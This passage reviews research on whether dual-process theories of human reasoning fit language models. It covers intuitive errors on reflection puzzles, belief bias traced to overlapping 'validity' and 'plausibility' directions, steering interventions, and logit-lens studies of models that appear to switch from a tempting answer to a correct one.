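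Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn both shallow heuristics and slower, more general algorithms, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too few serial steps. If so, a chain of thought could change the kind of processing a model does as well as the amount. This is still speculation, and Dalton mostly failed to show that a model uses the schoolbook carrying method when it writes out a sum.

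### Where the analogy fails

A language model uses the same weights for an immediate answer and for every token of a chain of thought. This rules out a simple version of the two-systems claim, in which one part of the network answers quickly and another takes over to deliberate. Training could still create components that are active mainly during long chains of thought, but they aren't built into the transformer architecture.

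Each token also takes about the same amount of computation, although attention requires somewhat more as the text gets longer. A chain of thought is slow only because it contains many tokens. Reciting a familiar poem takes far more forward passes than naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, but that doesn't make it more deliberate.

A more serious problem is that models lack a separate working memory, which Type 2 processing by definition depends on. The context can't fill that role, because a model also reads it when it answers immediately. A second task also can't fill up the context the way it fills up working memory in people, because adding text doesn't push the rest out unless the total exceeds the model's maximum length.

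A closer counterpart to working memory may exist inside the forward pass. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal representations that Claude can put into words and use for many tasks. When "France" is active among them, for example, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), note that these representations occupy a band of intermediate layers. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using them, it still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

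This result would be expected if only some of the model's processing depended on working memory. But the division between the two kinds of processing would then fall within individual forward passes, not between immediate answers and chains of thought. A single-process theorist could object that speaking fluently and recalling simple facts are easier for the model, so these abilities may survive damage that disrupts harder tasks. A stronger test would compare tasks of equal difficulty that differ in whether they require the workspace.

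## Do models make people's intuitive errors, and from the same cause?

Language models have made many of the same intuitive errors as people, though newer models avoid most of the classic ones. The causes may differ. When models judge whether arguments are valid, their internal representations of "valid" and "true" overlap. This overlap could produce belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, without two systems competing. It is less clear whether separate processes contribute to the overlap.

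### The rise and fall of the tempting answer

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 new puzzles in the style of Frederick's test. They also tested 455 people on only a few puzzles each. The table gives an example of each of the three types of puzzle. The first two examples come from an earlier version of the study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022).

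| Puzzle | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much does the camera cost? | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Seven people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. How long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? | 30 days | 59 days |

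The smallest models mostly misinterpreted the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered the question about the bats with "a lot". Larger models interpreted the wording better and gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The largest GPT-3 models gave it 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people. The trend reversed with ChatGPT. GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable model before ChatGPT, got only 5 percent of the puzzles right, while people got 38 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 got 59 percent right and ChatGPT-4 got 96 percent.

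Most of ChatGPT's answers included written reasoning, so Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement. When they told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its correct answers rose only from 5 to 28 percent because much of the algebra was wrong. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 percent. Written reasoning therefore helps but explains little of the newer models' success.

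The results were similar for 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, and the researchers counted "Antoni Gaudí" as an intuitive error only if the model gave the right city when asked separately where the church is. GPT-3-davinci-003 made the intuitive error on 72 percent of these questions, whereas ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88 percent.

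Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the older models' tempting answers must have come from a process like System 1, because language models can't deliberate internally. But they assumed this limitation and didn't test it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine several steps within a single forward pass, so a wrong answer without written reasoning doesn't show what kind of process produced it.

### Had the models seen the answers before?

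The original bat-and-ball problem and its solution were probably in the models' training data, so a model could answer 5 cents from memory. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore wrote new puzzles. A model can't recall the exact answers to these, but it may still have learned a formula that goes with the wording. In every puzzle like the one about the potato and the camera, the correct answer is the total minus the stated difference, divided by two. In the puzzles about doubling, it is the total time minus one. In puzzles like the one about the jackets, it is the length of time given in the question.

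Another of their experiments shows how quickly a model can pick up such formulas. Before each question, they gave GPT-3-davinci-003 other puzzles of the same type with solutions. Two examples raised its accuracy on puzzles like the one about the jackets from 2 to 92 percent. Seven raised it from 12 to 92 percent on the doubling puzzles, and 30 raised it from 0 to 78 percent on the price puzzles. The researchers concede that ChatGPT may have seen enough similar puzzles in training to solve some from memory, but they consider this less likely for the questions with false assumptions, which vary much more.

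A harder test would change a puzzle so that the formula no longer applies. Suppose a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 rather than $1 more than the camera. The camera then costs $0.40, but a model that relies on the formula should wrongly answer $0.20.

Memorisation may also have affected the results of *Decoding Stumpers* (Goldstein, Havin and colleagues, 2023), a study of riddles. In one riddle, Alex is a blood relative of Bobbie, and Bobbie of Charlie, but Alex and Charlie are not related. (One answer is that they are Bobbie's parents.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved an average of 58 percent of the riddles, compared with 38 percent for people. On reworded versions, the two models' average fell to 43 percent. The models may have remembered some of the originals, but nobody tested the reworded versions on people, so those may simply have been harder.

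In the same study, Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at thinking of a good solution than at recognising one, while the reverse is true of people. Error rates on reflection puzzles don't show this difference. When offered a right and a wrong solution, people who had solved the riddle always chose correctly, and those who had not did so 64 percent of the time. The models averaged 41 percent, which is worse than guessing.

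### Belief bias in people and models

Belief bias is a better test of whether models' errors have the same cause as people's than the reflection puzzles are, because researchers can vary an argument's logic and its believability independently. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

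In the easiest task, people and models had to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both nearly always chose the logical ending, and believability had no significant effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. In the Wason selection task, realistic rules helped most of the models, as well as people who took their time.

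The similarities went beyond average accuracy. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On the two easier tasks, the models were more confident about problems that people answered quickly, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for accuracy and believability.

In the Wason task, the models' errors were less like people's. When the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, people often choose the A and the 3. The models made this mistake less often than people but more often chose a card like the D, which cannot break the rule. Some of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

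Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired belief bias. Models may copy the faulty reasoning of the people who wrote their training text, or they may learn that most text is believable, so that favouring believable conclusions helps them predict the next word. If the second explanation is right, people and models could share the bias because both learned from a world in which believable conclusions are usually true.

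They also point out that one network can behave as if it had two systems. On the sentence-completion task, Chinchilla, an earlier Google DeepMind model, went from strongly biased to almost perfect when given a few examples. But they say a model might have learned an internal mechanism that chooses between competing intuitive and logical answers, and they call for researchers to look for it.

More recent models still have some human-like biases but not others. In the 2026 study *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did better than people on a version of the Wason task, except when ChatGPT was tested in Russian. But they showed signs of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The effect varied in size with the model and the language of the question.

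### Nudging software agents

Deliberation does not always make people less biased, and the same seems true of models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 software agents buy groceries in a simulated online shop. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories.

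For some agents, the shop had already selected one of the two products, which the researchers class as a Type 1 nudge because people tend to accept a default without thinking. For others, the shop labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, which they class as a Type 2 nudge because it works only if people take in the information.

On average, reasoning reduced the probability of keeping the preselected product from 92 to 86 percent, but raised the probability of choosing the labeled product from 96 to 98 percent. Without these nudges, both probabilities would be 50 percent. Models differed widely. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning eliminated the effect of the default, lowering the probability of keeping the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent.

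Dual-process theory predicts this pattern, but Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic". A single process could also produce it. An agent that reasons for longer may give more weight to relevant information, and customer satisfaction is relevant to a choice between two similar products, while preselection is not. It also may not be a mistake to follow the label.

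The comparison with people also makes a shared cause harder to infer. In the human experiment that the researchers adapted, both nudges worked, but people who enjoy effortful thinking responded only slightly differently from others, and the differences were inconsistent. Switching on an agent's reasoning is not the same as comparing people with different habits of thought, but the agents still fitted the dual-process prediction better than the people did.

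### When "true" looks like "valid"

To find out why models show belief bias, researchers have to look at their activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) examined the activations of ten open Qwen and Gemma models, using 1,280 syllogisms. Half the syllogisms had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". The models judged whether each argument was valid and, in a separate task, whether individual statements were true.

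The content effect here is the average gain in accuracy when belief and logic agree. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B accepted all valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.92 percent of those with false ones, a difference of 39.08 points. It rejected 98.04 percent of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.50 percent of those with true ones, a difference of 30.54 points. The average is 34.81 points, or 0.348 on a scale where 0 means belief has no influence and 1 means belief decides every answer. With a chain of thought, the content effect fell to 0.096.

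By this measure, the participants in the 1983 experiments on belief bias would score 0.47. But their bias took a different form from that of the ten models. Belief changed people's answers by 61 percentage points on invalid arguments and 33 on valid ones, so their main mistake was to accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions. In nine of the models, belief had a larger effect on valid arguments, and in the tenth it affected both kinds equally. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 29 percent of those with false ones, so its main mistake was to reject valid arguments for false conclusions. Some of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested showed the human pattern, so this difference does not hold for all language models.

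To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a direction for validity (a steering vector) from the model's activations at the last token before its answer. They subtracted the average for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" ones. They computed a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model called true or false. They grouped the examples by the model's answers rather than the correct ones because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid or true. In late layers, adding or subtracting either direction could reverse almost all the answers on the task it came from.

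The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models the researchers studied most closely. For comparison, the researchers computed directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another. Those directions had cosine similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13.

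Steering showed that the overlap can affect answers. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could change "false" to "true". Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where the direction from one task reversed more than three quarters of the answers in the other. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects, by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

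A simplified example shows how the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions could cause an error. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a model answers "valid" when its activations have a positive score along the validity direction. A true conclusion that moves the activations by 1 unit in the plausibility direction then adds 0.6 to the validity score. If an invalid argument's logic contributes −0.4, the total is 0.2 and the model wrongly answers "valid". This error doesn't require one system to propose an answer and another to fail to correct it.

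The example also suggests why a chain of thought helps. If written reasoning strengthens the contribution of logic from −0.4 to −2, the total becomes −1.4 and the model correctly answers "invalid", even though the overlap is unchanged. This fits the finding that chains of thought reduced the content effect and moved the "valid" and "invalid" answers further apart in the activations, without significantly changing the similarity of the two directions. But Bertolazzi and colleagues did not examine the activations during the reasoning, so they could not show how it reduced the bias.

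Chains of thought also don't always help this much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as often sharing the bias of direct answers, even when the models were told to ignore plausibility.

These results weaken one argument for dual-process theory, which is that belief bias increases when people have less chance to deliberate. Models show a similar increase when they answer without written reasoning, yet the same overlap is present with or without it. The pattern can therefore arise without a separate mechanism for the believable answer.

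Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the directions overlap because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so such arguments would be rare there. That would fit the models' tendency to reject them, but nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing the training data.

### Could two processes share one direction?

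A defender of dual-process theory can reply that the shared direction appears only at the end. The model has to answer with a single word, so everything that influences the answer must be combined before the model gives it. In the example above, one circuit might contribute the −0.4 from logic and another the 0.6 from belief. Measuring the sum cannot show whether the two came from separate circuits, although tracking the answer from layer to layer might.

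The best evidence for this reply comes from *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), which studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes syllogisms. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model initially leans towards B, because that would repeat the first premise. An attention head in a middle layer then suppresses B, which appears in both premises, and later heads carry C to the final position.

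This circuit works for arbitrary letters, and the model still needed it when Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words. But with words, additional attention heads that carry common knowledge seemed to influence the answer. Belief and logic therefore appear to come partly from different components, as the reply requires. However, GPT-2 Medium had to complete a conclusion, not judge whether one was valid, and the heads' roles were harder to separate in larger models.

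The overlap may also partly reflect the answer words, because "valid" and "true" are close in meaning and late layers prepare the next word. The answer words in the two comparison tasks, such as "harmless", are much less similar to "valid". Researchers could check this by having the model answer with arbitrary letters and changing which letter stands for "valid". If the directions remained similar, the overlap would be more likely to concern the judgments themselves.

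### Removing the bias

One way to avoid belief bias is to have another program do the logic. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a research competition with 960 syllogisms in which systems lost points if believability influenced their answers. In one entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translated each statement into formal logic and a theorem prover decided whether the argument was valid. The prover works only with symbols, so the meaning of the words can't affect its decision, although the translation can still be wrong.

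Bertolazzi and colleagues instead tried to separate validity from plausibility inside the model. They subtracted the average activations in the true-or-false task from those in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. At the best layer, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B.

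However, Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. Together with the smaller content effect, this implies that its accuracy rose from 64 to about 79 percent where belief and logic conflict, but fell from 99 to about 86 percent where they agree. The intervention removed much of belief's influence, which had helped the model on some problems and misled it on others, but did not make the model much better at logic.

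In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Adding a fixed multiple of it to the activations reduced bias in six of eight small models, but not in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B. Pushing the activations one way improved answers to valid arguments and pushing them the other way improved answers to invalid ones, so no single push could correct both kinds of error.

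They solved this by choosing the direction separately for each argument. The method compares the model's activations with stored examples from arguments of known validity, then pushes the answer towards the label that is more common among the closest matches. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised accuracy from 77.8 to 92.6 percent and reduced the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0, measured on a different scale from the one Bertolazzi and colleagues used.

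The model's activations thus contained information about validity that its answers did not fully reflect. This gives some support to the idea that belief overrides a separate logical process before the model answers. But the stored examples came with the correct labels, so the matching procedure may itself have supplied some of the information about validity.

Valentino and colleagues also tested whether fixed steering vectors made from syllogisms would improve models' performance on other kinds of deduction. On a test of reasoning from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 percent in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent in Gemma 2 9B. A vector that captured logical reasoning in general should have raised accuracy in both models.

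## Does a model first favour the intuitive answer and then correct it?

On at least some questions, many language models favour a tempting wrong answer in their middle layers and then switch to the right one. When asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, a model may favour Chicago before it switches to Springfield. A single process could produce this pattern, even though it looks like an intuition followed by a correction. Part of the pattern may also come from the way researchers read the layers.

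### Layers as time

A person who changes their mind often leaves traces, such as a mouse pointer that drifts towards one answer before turning to the other. A model that answers immediately leaves no such trace in its output, but its layers run in a fixed order, which Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) treat as a kind of time in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*. They count a question as hard for the model if the right answer emerges only in late layers. Every token passes through all the layers, so only the depth at which the answer emerges varies.

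Some evidence supports comparing a model's depth to time in human processing. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) found that earlier layers correspond more closely to how long people's eyes first rest on a word, while later layers correspond better to slower signals, such as the N400, a brain response to unexpected words. *Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path as the Human Brain* compared 17 models with the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook. The first layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones.

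Depth can also reflect how difficult a question is in general. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer that a vision model needed to solve a problem. The correlation between response time and layers needed was 0.80 across groups of trials, but only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence.

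### Measuring a change of mind

Hu and colleagues apply the logit lens at every layer and compare the probabilities of the correct answer and its competitor. For Illinois, the log-odds at layer ℓ are

log p_ℓ(Springfield) − log p_ℓ(Chicago)

Positive values mean Springfield is ahead, and negative values mean Chicago is. The table shows invented values for a six-layer model.

| Layer | Springfield | Chicago | Log-odds |
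|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 3% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 4% | 20% | −1.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | +0.7 |
| 6 | 60% | 10% | +1.8 |

The "change of mind" measure captures a preference for the wrong answer that later switches to the right one, as happens here between layers 4 and 5. The "time to decision" here is layer 5, the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end. It would still be layer 5 if Springfield had briefly led at layer 2 and then fallen behind.

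Hu and colleagues also add up the log-odds separately over the layers where they are negative and the layers where they are positive. In this example, the totals are 3.8 and 2.5 respectively. Each total reflects how strongly the model favoured that answer and for how many layers.

However, the log-odds compare only two answers. At layer 2, Chicago is three times as likely as Springfield but has a probability of only 3 percent, so the model's top prediction is probably something else. A model can therefore favour Chicago in this sense without having it as its provisional answer.

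### Six tasks and twenty models

The first version of the study tested three Llama-2 models and two vision models. A revised version, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, covers 20 open models and six kinds of task. The researchers presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Its 18 language models range from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 405B, and all answered without a chain of thought.

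| Task | Example | Tempting answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | Name the capital of Illinois | Chicago | Typed answers and keystrokes from 56 people |
| Recognising capitals | Choose Springfield or Chicago | Chicago | Choices and response times from 41 people |
| Categorising animals | A whale is a mammal | Fish | Choices, response times and mouse paths from 108 people |
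| Gender bias | A nurse who is somebody's grandfather is a man | Woman | None |
| Syllogisms | Judge whether an argument is valid | The answer that fits the conclusion's believability | Judgments and response times |
| Recognising objects | Identify a chair in a distorted image | None | Choices and response times from 17 sets of images |

Some items in the language tasks have a tempting wrong answer and others do not. For example, "fish" is a tempting wrong answer for a whale but the correct answer for a salmon. If something like human decision conflict occurs in models, they should shift more between answers and settle on one later for whales than for salmon.

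For the capitals, Hu and colleagues chose 11 countries and 31 US states where the city that first comes to mind, usually the largest, is not the capital. They recorded how long people took to start typing their final answer and how often they pressed backspace. The mouse paths, which came from an earlier experiment, show how far each person strayed from a straight line to the chosen answer, how often the pointer changed horizontal direction, and when it accelerated most.

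### Where the reversal appears

Where people would be expected to feel torn, the models generally seemed to favour the competitor before the correct answer. When recalling capitals, all three Llama-2 models favoured the competing city in intermediate layers, and later layers then raised the correct one. The pattern was similar when the prompt offered both cities, but the smallest model was slightly more confident in the right answer. On the animals, which were easier, the tempting category competed less.

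Gender bias and syllogisms did not fit the expected pattern. The Llama-2 results may explain the exception for syllogisms. Those models judged validity at about chance level. The smallest leaned slightly towards the right answer when belief and logic agreed and slightly towards the wrong one when they conflicted, and the other two did so a little more strongly. Belief thus influenced the models' answers, but a model that rarely reaches the right answer can't show much correction.

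Larger models were not always more human-like, even though the largest models answer best. When a model has learned the capital of Illinois very well, there may be little conflict left between the intuitive answer and the correct one.

### Do the layers predict what people do?

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the path through the layers helps predict human behaviour. They started with measures of the model's final answer, such as its probability and the model's overall uncertainty, then added one measure of the path at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. For response times and other signs of effort, they included only trials that people answered correctly.

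Many of the added measures improved the predictions. With Llama-2 7B, the best predictor of exact accuracy in recalling capitals was how highly the correct city ranked across all layers (F = 43.5; a larger F means stronger evidence of improvement). The best predictor of backspaces was the layer that most strongly promoted the correct city over its competitor (F = 21.5). When people chose between two cities, measures that compared the two answers best predicted both accuracy and response times. Hu and colleagues had expected this, because someone who sees both options only has to judge which is better.

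The gain does not depend on conflict, since it also appeared with images that had no tempting wrong answer. For these images, uncertainty summed over the layers of the larger vision model improved the prediction of accuracy in 94 percent of comparisons and of response times in 71 percent. The path through the layers may therefore reflect many kinds of difficulty, such as how hard it is to recognise a blurred chair. Results for syllogisms were again less consistent, and none of the measures from Llama-2 13B improved the predictions there. Hu and colleagues describe their results as predicting human behaviour without yet explaining it.

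*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026), a later study, found a much weaker link in ordinary reading. Riccio and Maturo used ten models to predict how long people spent on 81,957 words of English text. They calculated each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, at every layer. They then averaged the depths at which surprisal changed, weighted by the size of each change. If half of the change occurred a fifth of the way through the network and half at three fifths, the average depth would be 0.4.

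People read words more slowly when this average was higher, even when the words had the same final surprisal. But the improvement in prediction was only about 2 percent of the contribution of the model's final surprisal, and for two of the three model families it depended on a single collection of texts. Shuffling the layers removed the improvement, which suggests that their order matters. The depth after which surprisal stays close to its final value, a measure much like the time to decision, did not improve the predictions. This doesn't contradict the results on capitals, because most words in a text don't involve a choice between two competing answers, but it does suggest that a single turning point is a poor general measure of effort.

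### Can the logit lens show a change of mind?

The logit lens interprets every intermediate vector as if it came from the last layer, which can fail badly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input token.

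Even when the predictions look sensible, they can be biased, with the lens giving some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.007 bits on the same measure. Belrose and colleagues therefore warn against treating the sequence of predictions as beliefs that change with new evidence, since a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance.

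Such a bias could create a false reversal in the Illinois example. Suppose the lens makes Chicago look too likely at layer 3, lowering the log-odds by 2. The true value would then be +0.4 instead of −1.6, and Springfield would already be ahead.

The tuned lens reduces this problem by translating each layer's vector before decoding it:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓh + b_ℓ)

Here h is the vector at layer ℓ, the matrix A_ℓ converts it into the form the last layer uses, and b_ℓ is a constant correction. Belrose and colleagues train A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The decoded predictions are much less biased as a result. They also found that directions that strongly influence the tuned lens tend to strongly influence the model's own output.

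Hu and colleagues compared the two lenses on the models for which a trained tuned lens was available. The measures predicted human behaviour about equally well with either lens. But this check covered only the predictions, not the change of mind or the time to decision, so it doesn't rule out a false reversal. Riccio and Maturo also note that the 2025 version of the tuned-lens paper describes the available tuned lenses as severely undertrained. The newer Jacobian lens is also meant to correct for changes between layers, but a forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on that model.

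### An intuition or just a common word?

Even a perfectly accurate lens would not show why Chicago leads in the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four models. They found that early layers mostly guess very common tokens, which are the best guess when there is little information about the context. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of those early guesses.

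Chicago is probably a more common word than Springfield, so a model could favour it early on for reasons unrelated to Illinois. Comparing items with and without a competitor doesn't remove this problem, because where a capital is also the best-known city, the same preference for common words would favour the correct answer from the start.

Hu and colleagues also measured the probabilities of both cities after just the words "The capital", which don't name a state. They plotted these values but left them out of the statistical analysis. Subtracting the log-odds after "The capital" from the log-odds for the full question would show how much of Chicago's lead depends on the mention of Illinois.

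The labels in a task can cause a similar illusion. When Gupta and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B whether a text was positive or negative, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. A switch to "negative" would look like a correction, although "positive" was only the model's default. That default isn't an intuition about the text in the way that Chicago is an intuition about Illinois, though a dual-process theorist might still call it a Type 1 response.

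### Correction or accumulation?

Even if Chicago's early lead is real and does depend on Illinois, the late switch to Springfield need not be a correction. The log-odds equal the difference between the two tokens' logits, because the total used to normalise their probabilities cancels out. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it also raises or lowers the log-odds, apart from some rescaling. In the invented example, layers 2 to 6 contribute −1.1, −0.5, +0.5, +1.8 and +1.1, for a total of +1.8.

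The model could switch from Chicago to Springfield without any layer detecting that Chicago is wrong. The link between Illinois and its best-known city may reach the final position before the model has combined "Illinois" with "capital". A single process that gathers evidence would then produce a reversal whenever misleading evidence arrives first.

The rival psychological accounts can all explain the pattern. In the default-interventionist account, Chicago is the default answer and later layers correct it. In the parallel-competitive account, two computations start together, but the associative one finishes in fewer layers. In hybrid accounts, both cities are intuitive answers, and the conflict between them leads to further processing.

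Hu and colleagues distinguished layers that raise the right answer from layers that suppress the wrong one. They found layers that promoted one answer or the other, but none that worked mainly by suppression. This counts against a simple version of correction. Sloman's account, in which the rule-based system can suppress the associative one, would lead us to expect some suppressing layers. However, they measured whole layers, which could hide a single suppressing attention head like the one Kim and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium.

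### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Hu and colleagues only observed their models. They suggest testing whether people under time pressure behave more like a model's earlier layers. A match would strengthen the comparison between depth and time, but it would not distinguish between the accounts, because all of them are consistent with a hurried person answering "Chicago".

Intervening inside the model could reveal more, and Gupta and colleagues provide a precedent. They copied activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers. This change occurred near the depth where the tuned lens showed the available options reaching the top of the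 ranking. The model thus seems to work in two stages, first collecting the possible answers and then choosing among them. The second stage does not correct an intuitive answer from the first.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on the Illinois question by resetting the log-odds to zero at layer 3, which would remove Chicago's lead. If later layers add the same evidence whether or not Chicago is ahead, they should still contribute +3.4, and Springfield should win by 3.4 instead of 1.8. This would fit both the parallel-competitive account and a single process that gathers evidence. If conflict triggers the correction, as in hybrid accounts and some default-interventionist ones, the later contributions should shrink because nothing is left to correct. The researchers would also need to test an equally large but irrelevant change for comparison, since any change might disturb the later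 layers.

The next step would be to disable the components that raise the score of "Springfield" in the late layers and ask the model for the capital of France, where the obvious answer is right. If the model can no longer answer "Paris", the components probably help it recall capitals in general. If it still answers "Paris" but now says the capital of Illinois is Chicago, they are better candidates for a separate corrective process.

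## When two circuits compete, are they two systems?

Two competing circuits in a language model are two systems in the psychological sense only if they divide much of the model's work between them. Researchers have found several pairs of mechanisms that push a model towards different outputs, and they can sometimes disable one while the other keeps working. But most of these pairs handle a narrow kind of task, and a third mechanism is often involved.

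### Apple or Google?

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which predates the current generation of models, tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small copied the false answer in 96 percent of 10,000 such prompts.

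To see which components determined the model's answer, the researchers converted each component's output into token scores, as the logit lens does for the whole residual stream. They subtracted the score for "Apple" from the score for "Google". Attention blocks contributed more to the difference than MLPs did, and the early layers contributed almost nothing. A few of the model's 144 attention heads strongly raised the score for "Google" relative to "Apple". Two others, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution towards "Apple".

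These two heads attended to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, factual answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five, factual answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, the same change to three heads raised factual answers from 30 to 50 percent.

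This looks like the suppression that Sloman described, but two re-examinations in 2025 make that reading harder to defend.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They also found competition in Llama 3.1 8B, but no small group of heads that controlled it. One head strongly promoted the copied answer, while many heads each slightly promoted the factual one. Disabling the copying head or boosting the two strongest factual heads raised factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. About half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer, so the method may have missed specialised heads.

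The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small's factual answers rose from 5 to 50 percent. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" or "Assess" only moved the figure to 2 or 6 percent. A person who accepts a redefinition has to keep a supposition apart from what they believe, which Evans and Stanovich would class as Type 2 processing. GPT-2 small, however, seems to copy mainly because the sentence repeats, regardless of the instruction.

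The original prompts were also unrepresentative. More than half concerned cars or electronics, and many of the product names include the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts contained the correct answer in this way. When they multiplied the two heads' attention by ten, GPT-2 answered 71 percent of these prompts correctly, but only 23 percent of the others. For 45 percent of the others, it gave neither the fact nor the copied falsehood. The heads can suppress a copied falsehood such as "Google", but the correct answer, "Apple", has to come from somewhere else.

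Campregher and colleagues then tested whether the heads suppress only false answers, using prompts that contained true statements, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Multiplying the heads' attention by ten reduced correct answers to below 70 percent in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, which should not have happened if the heads suppressed only false answers. Pythia's wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" and "also".

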